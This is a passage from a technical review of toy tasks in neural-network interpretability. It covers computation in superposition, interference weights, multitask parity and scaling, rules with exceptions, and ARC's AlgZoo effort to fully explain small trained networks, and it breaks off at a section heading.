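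The networks learned the task with dense rather than sparse codes. Every neuron had a substantial weight for every input. Typically about three quarters of these weights were near 0.1 and the rest near −0.25, in no visible pattern. For any pair of inputs, the signs of the weights divide the neurons into four classes. Class A has positive weights for both inputs, class C has negative weights for both, and B1 and B2 have one of each. The table gives the output of each class with a bias of 0.05, leaving out the other inputs.

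| Class | Neither input is 1 | Only x1 is 1 | Only x2 is 1 | Both are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 (positive weight for x1) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 (positive weight for x2) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 × (A − B1 − B2 + C) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is exactly x1 AND x2. Other combinations of the four classes give other functions, such as OR. The remaining inputs add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over the many neurons in each class.

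Newgas attributes the preference for dense weights to the number of neurons that contribute to each answer. With sparse codes, only the neurons shared by two codes help compute their AND (100 out of 10,000 in the example above), while in the dense solution every neuron helps. Newgas estimates that the variance of the readout is proportional to s²/d in the dense solution, but falls only as about 1/√d with sparse codes. The dense solution should therefore have lower variance when the layer is wide and few inputs are active.

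This argument is about growth rates and applies less to the networks he trained. For 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, Hänni and colleagues' formula puts about two thirds of the neurons in every code, so their construction is not sparse at that size either.

With ten or more active inputs, training began to find poorer solutions than the dense one, especially in narrow layers. Some networks added the two inputs and multiplied the sum by about 0.4, while others left the first layer almost at its random starting values and relied on the readout. Even networks with 4,950 neurons, enough for one per pair of inputs, kept the dense arrangement.

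These networks produce more ANDs than they have neurons, but the setup makes this much easier. Neither their inputs nor their outputs are in superposition, and with 1,000 neurons the readout has about ten million weights.

### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

Another toy seemed to give more direct evidence. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1. The network had a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its neurons' output. This connection supplied the x, so the neurons only had to compute ReLU(x).

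If each neuron handled one input and the network ignored the other 50, the squared error per active input would average 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06, and its weights were not concentrated on any half of the inputs, so 50 neurons appeared to be computing 100 functions.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a detail of the set-up. Braun and colleagues had represented each input by a random direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Such directions are nearly at right angles but not exactly, so the residual connection mixed a little of every input, typically about 3%, into every output. The neurons therefore had two jobs, computing the ReLUs and correcting the mixing. Bhagat and colleagues rewrote the task to separate them:

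target for output i = ReLU(xi) + the sum over j of Mij xj

The table M holds the mixing, so changing M alters the mixing but not the ReLU task. If the network really shared neurons to compute 100 ReLUs, it should still beat the 50-function baseline with M set to zero, but it did not. As the mixing increased from zero, the loss at first fell almost in proportion, so the network scored better on what looks like a harder task.

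Bhagat and colleagues tested the one remaining defence, that the mixing only helps gradient descent to find a good solution, which would then work without it. They trained a network with mixing, removed the mixing and continued training. The loss jumped at once to the baseline or above, which rules out this defence.

Their explanation of what the network does is less complete. The neurons' weights lay mostly in the 50 directions that M amplifies most, which suggests that the network was fitting the mixing. Weights calculated from M alone, with no training, also beat the baseline but did not match the trained network.

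The original comparison failed because its baseline covered only one alternative, a network that computes half of the functions and ignores the rest. A low loss ruled out this alternative but did not show that the network computed all 100 functions. Braun and colleagues had also evaluated each network only at the sparsity it was trained on, and had concluded that sparsity mattered less than expected. Bhagat and colleagues tested each network at many sparsities and found two distinct solutions that the earlier tests had missed. Networks trained on dense inputs used one neuron for each of about half of the inputs and approximated the rest with a constant.

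### Changing the loss

A small change to the toy later produced the effect that Braun and colleagues had been looking for. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. Suppose a network can either compute half of the functions perfectly and have an error of 1 on the others, or have an error of 0.8 on all of them. The average squared error is 0.5 in the first case and 0.64 in the second, so training on squared error favours ignoring half of the functions. The average fourth powers are 0.5 and 0.41, so training on those favours spreading the error across all the functions.

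As expected, the networks trained on squared error computed 50 functions and ignored the other 50. Those trained on the fourth power of the error computed all 100 about equally well, though each output was somewhat too small. Every exponent above 2 that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried gave this same kind of solution.

This time there is evidence about the mechanism as well as the loss. Each input has a code of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codes. By the same arithmetic as for random codes, two codes share about 0.6 of a neuron on average, so an active input affects the other outputs only slightly. When the researchers moved the activations of one input's code onto another's, the second input's output became the largest in every pair they tested. They also rebuilt the network from its list of codes and three numbers: the weight inside a code, the weight outside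 it and the scale of the readout. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times the trained network's, compared with 28 times for a network that computes half of the functions.

The 28-fold gap exaggerates the difference because fourth powers heavily penalize any function that a network leaves out. The transplanted activations and the rebuilt network are better evidence, and together they make a good case that a trained network can compute more functions than it has neurons. It is still unclear how often this happens. Shi and colleagues point out that the network has a single layer and no error correction, and call for tests with other tasks and objectives. The result also depends on a loss chosen to encourage sharing, and language models are not trained on squared or fourth-power errors.

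### Interference in the weights

When features share dimensions, the connections between them overlap too. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies this overlap in the network of Elhage and colleagues. It treats the network as a set of simple circuits, one per feature, each of which copies its input to its output. The matrix WᵀW gives the effective weight from each input feature to each output feature. Without compression, it would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

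For example, a network can store five equally sparse features in two dimensions as the corners of a pentagon. If each feature's direction has length 1, the weight from a feature to itself is 1, to each of its two neighbours 0.31, and to each of the other two −0.81. The task requires only the five weights of 1. The other 20 are interference weights, which exist only because the features share two dimensions. On this view, the circuits are in superposition as well as the features, but the toy still does not compute in superposition, because every output has its own ReLU.

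Interference weights make it harder to read circuits from a network's weights. They affect the output and may be one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network fail. But they do not help the network with its task, so an explanation of what it has learned should probably leave them out. Olah and colleagues are not certain that ignoring them is safe, and they describe their whole note as preliminary.

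There are two possible ways to separate real weights from interference weights. One compares each weight with the value it would have if the network had room for every feature. The other removes each weight in turn and counts it as real if the loss rises. In a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, real weights were consistent between two networks trained from different random seeds, while interference weights were unrelated. The toy model also reproduced patterns that researchers had seen in features extracted from a small language model with a sparse autoencoder.

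In that toy, the real weights are large enough to pick out by size. Olah and colleagues therefore built a harder one, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, in which the outputs depended on several inputs with weights of different sizes. Some real weights were no larger than the interference, so a size cutoff would either lose part of the circuit or include interference.

Removing weights one at a time avoids this problem but is impractical for large models, since ten million features would mean testing 10^14 possible connections. Olah and colleagues tried measures that take less compute, such as a weight's size, its average effect and how often it has any effect. These looked much more promising when judged by the share of the total benefit to the loss they captured than by the share of the real weights they found.

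## Which properties of practical models should a toy task have?

No class of toy tasks is rich enough for every purpose, so Olah and colleagues had to build a second, harder toy to study interference weights. A class is rich enough for a claim if it has the properties the claim depends on and researchers can adjust them. Modular addition is enough to show that training can find an unexpected algorithm, but not to study superposition. Researchers need to adjust a property because they cannot tell what it does if it never varies. Bhagat and colleagues traced an apparent case of computation in superposition to the mixing of inputs, which was possible only because they could set the mixing to zero.

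Seven properties of practical models matter for many of the claims that researchers test on toys:

- Gradient descent, not a designer, finds the solution.
- The network has more features than neurons, and most inputs are 0 most of the time.
- The data contain many subtasks, some much more common than others.
- The network can build later features from earlier ones.
- General rules have exceptions that the network must memorise.
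- More than one procedure solves the task.
- Researchers can vary the size of the task and the network until a trend shows.

### Learned solutions and crowded neurons

Training may find a different solution from the one someone designs. Adler and colleagues found code patterns much more often in networks trained on DNF formulas than in random weights, but the trained neurons differed from the hand-made design. These neurons computed a soft AND, ReLU(x1 + x2 − b), where b depends on the sizes of the values and need not be 1. Newgas's networks, trained on Universal-AND, learned dense codes instead of the sparse ones in the proof. The useful measurements are how many random starts reach a solution and how often the expected pattern occurs compared with chance.

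Kong and colleagues point out two ways to crowd a network using DNF formulas. Adding clauses increases the number of features, and narrowing the layer leaves less room for them. They measured the crowding with the matrix WᵀW, computed from the first-layer weights. The entry for two variables is large when they have similar weights into the same neurons. Ideally, only pairs of variables in the same clause have large entries. In an example with eight neurons and eight clauses, they saw clear codes for four of the clauses, and for all eight after splitting the neurons by clause.

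A toy task should let researchers set crowding and sparsity separately. On uniformly random inputs, a clause of four variables is true on one input in 16, but each variable is true half of the time, so the clauses are sparse even though the inputs are not. Proofs about computation in superposition usually assume sparse inputs, so researchers who want to test them must change the input distribution as well as the number of clauses.

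### Many subtasks of unequal frequency

A language model needs some skills in almost every sentence and others almost never. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used this to explain a puzzle: the average loss of language models falls smoothly as they grow, yet particular abilities can appear suddenly. They conjecture that knowledge comes in discrete units, that networks learn the most frequently used units first, and that the frequencies follow a power law. To show that this could work, they extended sparse parity to many subtasks:

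1. Each input consists of control bits, one for each subtask, followed by task bits.
2. Each subtask has its own randomly chosen set of task bits, and its answer is their parity.
3. Exactly one control bit is 1, and it determines which subtask the network must solve.
4. Subtask k appears with a frequency proportional to k^−(a+1), where the experimenter chooses a.

For example, suppose there are three subtasks and six task bits. Subtask 2 uses task bits 1, 3 and 6, and subtask 3 uses task bits 2, 3 and 5. If the control bits are 010 and the task bits are 101100, the network must solve subtask 2. Its three bits are 1, 1 and 0, so the answer is 0. If only the control bits change, to 001, the network must solve subtask 3. Its three bits are 0, 1 and 0, so the answer is 1.

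The main experiment used 100 task bits and 500 subtasks of three bits each, with a = 0.4. Each task bit therefore belonged to 15 subtasks on average. In a batch of 20,000 examples, the most common subtask had about 6,900 and the rarest about one.

The frequencies determine how the average loss should fall. Suppose a network has learned the n most common subtasks perfectly and can only guess on the others. A guess between two equally likely answers costs one bit of loss, so the average loss equals the share of examples that belong to unlearned subtasks:

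L(n) = the sum over k > n of k^−(a+1) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes all the frequencies add up to 1. For large n, the sum is close to the area under the curve x^−(a+1) from n to infinity, which is n^−a / a. This gives

L(n) ≈ n^−a / (aZ)

With a = 0.5, the loss is proportional to 1/√n, so learning four times as many subtasks halves the loss. If the list of subtasks is infinite, Z is about 2.61, and the loss is 0.077 bits after 100 subtasks and 0.038 bits after 400. Choosing other fixed values for the loss before and after learning a subtask would shift and stretch the curve but leave the exponent unchanged.

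With two further assumptions, this result also gives the parameters and training time needed to halve the loss. If every subtask uses the same number of parameters, halving the loss requires four times as many parameters. If the time needed to learn a subtask is inversely proportional to its frequency, subtask 4n takes 4^1.5 = 8 times as many steps to learn as subtask n, so halving the loss requires eight times as much training.

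Michaud and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped sharply, with the drops coming roughly in order of subtask frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) also notes that each parity has its own sharp transition as parameters, data or training steps increase.

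The exponents fit less well than the overall picture. With a = 0.4, the loss should fall as the number of steps to the power −0.29, but the measured exponent was about −0.45. Michaud and colleagues attribute the difference to rare subtasks being learned faster than expected. Learning time scaled as the frequency to the power −0.81 instead of −1. With this correction, the same derivation predicts an exponent of −0.4/(1.4 × 0.81), or about −0.35, which explains less than half of the gap.

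The limited number of subtasks may explain some of the rest. According to the power law, going from 50 to 200 learned subtasks should divide the loss by 1.7. When there are only 500 subtasks in all, the same increase divides the loss by 3.4, because far fewer remain to be learned. The exponents also depend on the training method. They changed when *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) varied the settings of Adam, a common form of gradient descent, and they never matched a simple prediction exactly.

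It is harder to establish that language has this property. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) that a small Pythia model predicted correctly and confidently, and grouped them by gradient similarity, on the assumption that predictions with similar gradients use the same skill. The group sizes fell with rank with an exponent of about −1.24, while the way loss falls with model size had led them to expect −1.08. They also tried the method on multitask parity, where the true exponent was −1.4, and got about −1.1. Since the method was off by 0.3 on a task with a known answer, its agreement to within 0.16 on language is only weak evidence.

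### Features built from earlier features

The subtasks in multitask parity are independent, but many practical skills depend on simpler ones. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) therefore allows several control bits to be 1 at once. Each subtask has its own task bits, and the answer is the parity of all the task bits in the subtasks whose control bits are 1. An example is atomic if one control bit is 1 and composite if several are.

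The main experiment had four atomic subtasks of four bits each and one composite subtask, the parity of all 16 bits. Networks with two hidden layers learned the atomic subtasks before the composite one. Of 40 networks trained on all five subtasks, 27 learned the composite one within two billion samples, typically within 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained only on composite examples did. This second group had at least as many composite examples, so the atomic examples must account for the difference.

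Broad training may help because the first hidden layer can compute the four small parities and the second can combine them. Depth did help, but 19 of 40 networks with only one hidden layer also learned the composite subtask, though much more slowly. Michaud and colleagues conclude that broad training has some benefit that does not come from combining early features in later layers. That benefit may be a smaller leap. Leaving aside the control bits, a 16-bit parity has a leap of 16 on its own, but the leap is 4 if the target also includes the four small parities, because every variable in the large product already appears in a small one.

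The composite subtask is still a parity, so the order in which a network combines the bits makes no difference to the answer. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) made the order matter by arranging subtasks in a tree. The top subtask returns the parity of its own bits. Every other subtask returns the NAND of its parent's answer and its own parity, where NAND is 0 only if both inputs are 1. The network receives the bits, a label for the subtask and the right answer, but not the tree.

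Since the components are known, researchers can predict the loss at each stage of learning. Suppose a subtask returns the NAND of two parities. On random inputs the answer is 1 three quarters of the time, so a network that always gives 1 a probability of 75% has a loss of about 0.81 bits. Once the network has learned one parity, it can predict the answer perfectly when that parity is 0 but only at chance when it is 1. That reduces the loss to half a bit, and learning the other parity reduces it to zero. In an experiment with 32 such subtasks, each combining its own parity with one that all of them shared, Minniti and colleagues highlight a subtask whose loss levelled off close to half a bit before falling sharply.

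### Rules with exceptions

None of these tasks requires a network to memorise anything. Forming the past tense of English verbs does, because "jump" becomes "jumped" but "go" becomes "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) defines a task with an adjustable share of exceptions, ε. Each input is a list of random numbers. Its label follows a fixed rule (the sign of a weighted sum of those numbers) with probability 1 − ε, and is otherwise chosen at random, so the network can only memorise it.

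These coin tosses affect training in the same way as label noise, but the researchers know which labels were coin tosses, so they measure two errors. The memorisation error is the share of coin-toss labels that the trained model gets wrong, and the generalisation error is the share of new inputs on which it breaks the rule. With 10,000 examples and ε = 0.1, about 1,000 labels are coin tosses, and about 500 of them agree with the rule. A model that has learned only the rule therefore has a memorisation error of about 50% and a generalisation error of zero. A lookup table that guesses on new inputs has a memorisation error of zero and a generalisation error of about 50%.

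Farné and colleagues analysed models that learn only how to weight a fixed set of features. A stronger penalty on large weights could improve such a model's use of the rule while making it forget more of the exceptions, so models that applied the rule equally well could differ widely in how many exceptions they remembered. In a version of the task with CIFAR-10 photographs, this conflict was much weaker in deeper networks that learned their own features. A researcher could apply the same method to a DNF formula by replacing a chosen share of the training labels with random ones.

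Adding a single exception to a toy task can change a study's conclusion. In transitive inference, a model learns that A > B and B > C and must infer that A > C. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) adds one pair that breaks the order. For example, a model might learn A > B > C > D > E > F > G along with E > C, which creates a loop between C, D and E. It should memorise the loop and still infer that B > F.

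They proved that a simple class of models answers such questions by giving each item a rank and adding a separate response for each pair it was trained on. The balance between the two depends on how the model represents pairs. A model that uses only ranks generalises but cannot store the loop, while one that uses only pair-specific responses stores every trained pair but cannot infer the others. Models that combine the two can both generalise and store the loop, but only for some representations and some strengths of the penalty on large weights. Generalisation is not sensitive to the representation in this way when the task has no exception, so a study of that simpler task would have made generalisation look more robust than it is.

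### More than one solution

To show which algorithm networks prefer, researchers need a task that at least two algorithms can solve, and preferably a setting that shifts the balance between them. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention, and increasing it moved their networks from the pizza algorithm towards the clock algorithm.

In the tree of parities, the relevant setting is how often child subtasks appear compared with their parents. When Minniti and colleagues made children 1.1 times as frequent, the networks learned the parents first, which suggests that they built on the parents' answers. When children were five times as frequent, the networks learned most of them before their parents, which suggests that they computed each child directly. The correct answers were the same in both cases. The two procedures are inferred from the order and size of the drops in loss across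 three random seeds, not from the weights.

*Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025) also examined the network's activations. The models had to infer two subtasks and their composition from examples within a single input. When the composite part was short (lengths of 10, 10 and 4 for the three parts), performance on it rose only after the model had learned the subtasks, and a simple readout could recover the intermediate answers from the activations throughout. When it was long (4, 4 and 16), the model could solve the composite task from enough examples before it had learned the subtasks. In this setting, the readout worked well at the start of the composite part and less well later, which suggests that the model could both compose the subtasks and infer the composite task directly from examples.

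### A size that shows a trend

Many claims about practical models concern how they change as they grow, and supporting such claims requires evidence from more than one network. Minniti and colleagues trained networks of ten widths on trees whose frequencies they had set to follow power laws with three different exponents. The slopes of the fitted loss curves were within 1.4%, 3.5% and 5.7% of the predictions. When they varied the amount of data, the errors were 10% to 27%, even though they fitted only the middle part of each curve, and the result depended on where they chose to start and end that part.

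Researchers also have to choose the right size to vary. In their capacity experiment, Adler and colleagues varied the number of neurons but not the number of inputs, so the experiment did not establish what caused the limit.

### Five toy classes compared

The next table rates five classes of toy task, including finding the second-largest number in a list. The ratings are an editorial judgement, not taken from a published source. "Adjustable" means an ordinary setting controls the property. "Present" means the class has the property but offers little control over it. "Addable" means a researcher would have to change the standard task to include it. The column for multitask parity includes its compositional and tree versions.

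| Property | DNF formulas | Modular addition | Universal-AND | Multitask parity | Second-largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution learned by gradient descent | present | present | present | present | present |
| More features than neurons, with sparse inputs | adjustable | absent | adjustable | partly present | absent |
| Subtasks of unequal frequency | adjustable | absent | addable | adjustable | addable |
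| Later features built from earlier ones | present | present | absent | adjustable | present |
| Rules with exceptions | addable | addable | addable | addable | addable |
| More than one solution | present | adjustable | present | adjustable | present |
| Variable size | adjustable | adjustable | adjustable | adjustable | adjustable |

Some ratings are simplifications. Multitask parity is rated only "partly present" for sparse inputs because its control bits are sparse but half of its task bits are 1. In a DNF formula on uniform inputs, a clause's length determines how often it is true. Adding exceptions to modular addition would break the symmetry that made its networks interpretable.

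### What each added property costs

Networks trained on richer tasks are harder to explain. Sorting the columns was enough to make the codes visible in the DNF network with 16 inputs. But when Michaud and colleagues drew the connections of a network trained on six atomic and two composite parities, the connections were dense and had no obvious structure. They tried to keep one composite skill and remove the other by deleting neurons, but in many cases a little training partly recovered the unwanted skill. How entangled the two skills were varied with the random seed. Training the network further with an extra penalty on the weights separated the skills, but it also changed the network being studied. Hierarchical tasks also favour deeper networks, and Adler and colleagues have no finished method for reading codes in those.

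Checking an explanation also gets harder. In the tree of parities, Minniti and colleagues knew every component in advance. They then studied a small transformer that turns digits into English number names, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". The task is still simple, but nobody had specified the network's components, so they had to infer them from its training history. They built a second model from the inferred components, and it chose the same next word as the original in 84.7% of cases. They leave open whether the inferred components would be stable across training runs, and whether changing them would show how the original network works.

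Each added property also multiplies the number of experiments. Seven properties with two settings each give 128 combinations, or 640 networks with five random starts per combination. Changing one property at a time from a common starting point takes only eight combinations, but it misses effects that appear only when two properties change together.

### No list guarantees resemblance

A toy task could have all seven properties and still work differently from a language model, since the list contains only properties that researchers already suspect are important. A task's design can also build in the expected result. Multitask parity consists of separate subtasks, so its smooth average loss unsurprisingly breaks down into separate drops. The experiment shows that such drops can produce a smooth curve, but not that they do so in language models. In the Pythia models, the loss on most tokens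 improved at several model sizes, not in one drop. In their 2023 study, Michaud and colleagues concede that a gradual process might be a simpler explanation. In their 2025 work, they call their own composite task "fairly contrived" and note that self-driving cars do well without training on a broad collection of text.

The list is therefore more reliable for spotting differences between a toy and practical models than for establishing that they are alike. There is a specific reason to doubt that a finding will carry over if it depends on a property that practical models lack, or if the toy lacks a property that could reverse it. A finding from a toy that has every property on the list may still fail to carry over.

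Researchers can also test the resemblance by comparing a toy task with real cases. Cheng and Lippl checked their task against poker, where one starting hand can be favoured over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. The generalisations rewarded in their task were usually correct for poker hands too. Liu describes a project in which a simple dataset failed to reproduce a large model's strange behaviour, and making the dataset more complex did not help. The solution was to start from the real data, which turned out to have a parameter that could be used to simplify them.

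## How small can a network be and still resist full explanation?

A trained network can be hard to explain even when its task has few of the seven properties. Finding the second-largest number in a list involves no rare subtasks, exceptions or sparse features. Yet a substantial effort at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that studies how to keep AI systems from behaving dangerously, has failed to fully explain a network with 432 weights trained to do it.

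The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, presents small networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on four simple tasks. The largest network that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC favors ambitious interpretability over pragmatic interpretability, arguing that researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding very complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones.

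### Two standards for an explanation

ARC treats an explanation of a network as a calculation of how well the network performs. A mechanistic estimate deduces the network's accuracy from its weights, without measuring it on sampled inputs. Such an estimate can still be poor. For a network that must choose among ten positions, 10% is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, and it requires no analysis.

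One of ARC's standards compares a mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy with random sampling, which runs the network on random inputs and counts the right answers. The 432-parameter network is right 95.3% of the time. With N samples, the typical sampling error is √(0.953 × 0.047 / N), or about 0.2 percentage points for 10,000 samples. Each sample takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications, so a mechanistic estimate has to be as accurate with fewer than 30 million. A single estimate can be close by luck, so ARC averages the squared error over many versions of the network, made by adding noise to the weights or training from different random seeds.

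The Alignment Research Center (ARC) introduced the matching sampling principle in *Competing with sampling* (2025). ARC conjectures that, given suitable advice about the network, some mechanistic method always does at least as well as sampling for the same amount of compute.

The other standard, surprise accounting, measures explanations in bits. An event with probability 1 in 2^b has b bits of surprise. The total for an explanation includes the surprise of every fact it relies on, plus whatever surprise remains afterwards. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) illustrates this with a Boolean circuit that outputs "true" on all 256 of its inputs. If each output were a coin toss, this would be 256 bits of surprise. ARC's best explanation brings the total down to 23 bits.

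ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. Picking the best of a trillion random networks, for example, takes about 40 bits. The total depends on the alternatives considered. Learning that a gate is an OR adds one bit if there were two equally likely kinds of gate, such as OR and AND, and two bits if there were four. ARC has no principled way to choose the alternatives.

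### Ten weights that compare two numbers

The networks that ARC has studied longest are recurrent, meaning that they read a list one number at a time and update the same neurons at each step. The smallest has two neurons and reads two numbers, x0 and x1:

- h1 = ReLU(u x0)
- h2 = ReLU(A h1 + u x1)
- scores = B h2

Here u holds two input weights, A holds four recurrent weights, and B holds four output weights. The network's answer is the position with the higher score. The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one.

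ARC wrote a perfect solution by hand. It sets u = (1, −1), the rows of A to (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and the rows of B to (1, −1) and (−1, 1). After the network processes the first number, x0, the neurons hold ReLU(x0) and ReLU(−x0). After the second, x1, they hold ReLU(x1 − x0) and ReLU(x0 − x1), and the two scores are x1 − x0 and x0 − x1. For the numbers 3 and 1, the scores are −2 and 2, so the network correctly chooses the second position.

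The trained network is an imperfect version of the handmade one. ARC rescaled its neurons so that u is exactly (1, −1), which does not change the network's output. The weights in A and B then have the same signs as in the handmade network but different sizes. Suppose x0 is positive, and let the first column of A be (−p, q), where p is at most 1 and q is at least 1. The neurons' final values are ReLU(x1 − p x0) and ReLU(q x0 − x1). The second score minus the first, Δ, should be positive when x0 is larger than x1. It equals t ReLU(q x0 − x1) − s ReLU(x1 − p x0), where s and t are positive numbers that come from B.

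| Position of x1 | Active neurons | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| below p x0 | second | t(q x0 − x1), always positive |
| between p x0 and q x0 | both | (sp + tq) x0 − (s + t) x1 |
| above q x0 | first | −s(x1 − p x0), always negative |

The answer is always right in the top and bottom rows, because x1 is below x0 in one and above it in the other. When x0 is negative, there are three more regions of the same kind. The network can therefore make mistakes only in the two middle regions, where Δ has the form a0x0 − a1x1 and a0 and a1 should be equal. In the trained network, they agree to about one part in 2,048 (2^11). If a0 is larger by that amount, the network gives the wrong answer for x0 = 1 and x1 = 1.0002.

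A mismatch of 1/2,048 tilts the boundary between the two answers by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each middle region, so the two errors together cover about 1/2,048 of a radian. The test inputs are Gaussian, so all directions in the plane of x0 and x1 are equally likely, and the error rate is this angle divided by the full circle of 2π. That is about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate ARC measured. Estimating the rate this accurately by sampling would take tens of thousands of inputs.

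ARC's count of surprise comes to about 40 bits:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 weights | 10 |
| Whether each recurrent weight is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients match to one part in 2^11 in both middle regions | 22 |

The third row looks redundant. Only one neuron is active in an outer region, so the ratio of the two coefficients there is the size of a recurrent weight (q in the top row of the previous table), which ARC had already compared with 1. Without the third row, the total is 36 bits.

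ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation used, because training probably had to make the coefficients in the middle regions almost equal. ARC did not measure this match, so even for a network with ten weights, the claim of full understanding is less certain than the error rate.

The analysis covers every region, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For longer lists, it would need more bits than the weights contain and far more compute than sampling.

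### From 32 weights to 432

The 32-parameter network has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC reduced the number of cases by treating nearly symmetric parts of the network as exactly symmetric. It produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, one using more compute than the other, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC is less sure that its understanding is complete as measured by surprise accounting. The analysis was good enough for researchers to build an improved version by hand, which is right 99.99% of the time.

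For the 432-parameter network, which has 16 neurons and reads ten numbers, ARC looked for features instead of going through regions. Neurons 2 and 4 form a nearly separate circuit that keeps track of the largest number so far. At each step, with x as the new number, they update approximately as follows:

- neuron 2 becomes ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)
- neuron 4 becomes ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

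Neurons 6 and 7 read from this pair. Neuron 6 becomes ReLU(neuron 2 − x), and neuron 7 becomes ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4 − x). The table tracks all four neurons through an example.

| New number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 2 + neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.4 |

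The sum of neurons 2 and 4 is the largest number so far, or 0 if all the numbers are negative. Neuron 7 holds the gap between that maximum and the newest number. Neuron 6 holds the same gap, except that its maximum leaves out the number just before the newest one. Neurons 6 and 7 differ in the last row because the omitted number, 1.1, was the largest. Neuron 1 instead leaves out the number two places before the newest. These "leave-one-out" maxima are useful for this task because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest number the maximum.

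ARC extended the idea by hand into a 22-neuron network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time. This shows that leave-one-out maxima can solve the task, but it doesn't explain how the trained network reaches 95.3%. ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the handmade network, which has 726 weights, so the trained network must use a more compact arrangement. The five neurons above have few strong connections, but most of the other 11 are densely connected. The update rules are also only approximate, and their errors matter more for neurons that depend on many others. ARC has not worked out how these errors affect the output.

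ARC therefore has no adequate mechanistic estimate for this network. It has posed the problem as an open challenge and would consider a mechanistic estimate that matches sampling a major breakthrough.

### Attempts by readers

At least two readers took up the challenge in the comments on the forum copy of *AlgZoo*. One modelled neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 as weighted sums of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. This approximation explained 99.2% of the variation in these neurons' activity, though only about 95% on some subsets of inputs. The commenter could only partly explain how the network's weights produce this pattern, and had not examined ten of the other neurons.

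The other, Martin Keane, looked at the whole network and found that silencing almost any neuron sharply reduced accuracy. He described the hidden activations as following a spiral, and the output weights as converting the spiral's angle into a position. A smaller offset indicates which of the two leading numbers is larger. Another commenter asked him to turn this into a mechanistic estimate, which would mean deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them.

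Keane then worked out which ReLUs are active at each step. Once these are known, each step is linear, so he could combine several steps into one matrix. He needed a separate matrix for each of the 90 ordered pairs of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy. This is progress on the mechanism, but the calculation includes only the two largest numbers. Keane had found earlier that setting the other eight to zero raises the network's accuracy from 95.3% to 100%. The network's mistakes must therefore depend on those eight numbers, so a calculation that omits them cannot explain the mistakes.

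Neither attempt produced an estimate to compare with sampling. Later attempts should be easier to score, because the software library *candle-mi 0.1.8* includes code for comparing estimates with the measured accuracy of AlgZoo networks.

### Larger random networks are easier

Some networks with far more weights are much easier to estimate. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary layered networks with random, untrained weights. One had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 328,000 weights. With the same compute, the paper's best methods estimated this network's average output with 10 to 100 times less squared error than sampling.

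Their method tracks the distribution of activations through the network one layer at a time. For example, if a neuron's input is Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, its average output after the ReLU can be calculated without sampling as 2/√(2π), or about 0.80. The simplest version tracks little more than averages. More elaborate versions also track how neurons vary together and how far their distributions depart from a Gaussian.

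This works because each neuron in a wide random layer adds up many nearly independent inputs, so the distributions stay close to Gaussian. The advantage over sampling was about a thousandfold with two hidden layers, but the most elaborate version did worse than sampling with eight. Training also makes the weights depend on one another. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues leave trained networks as an open problem and suggest treating their weights as a structured part plus a random part. ARC has launched a contest with AIcrowd to improve the estimates for random networks.

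The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. The 432-parameter network is hard to explain partly because it is small and trained, so almost every neuron matters and there are too few neurons for their errors to average out.

### Shorter proofs need more understanding

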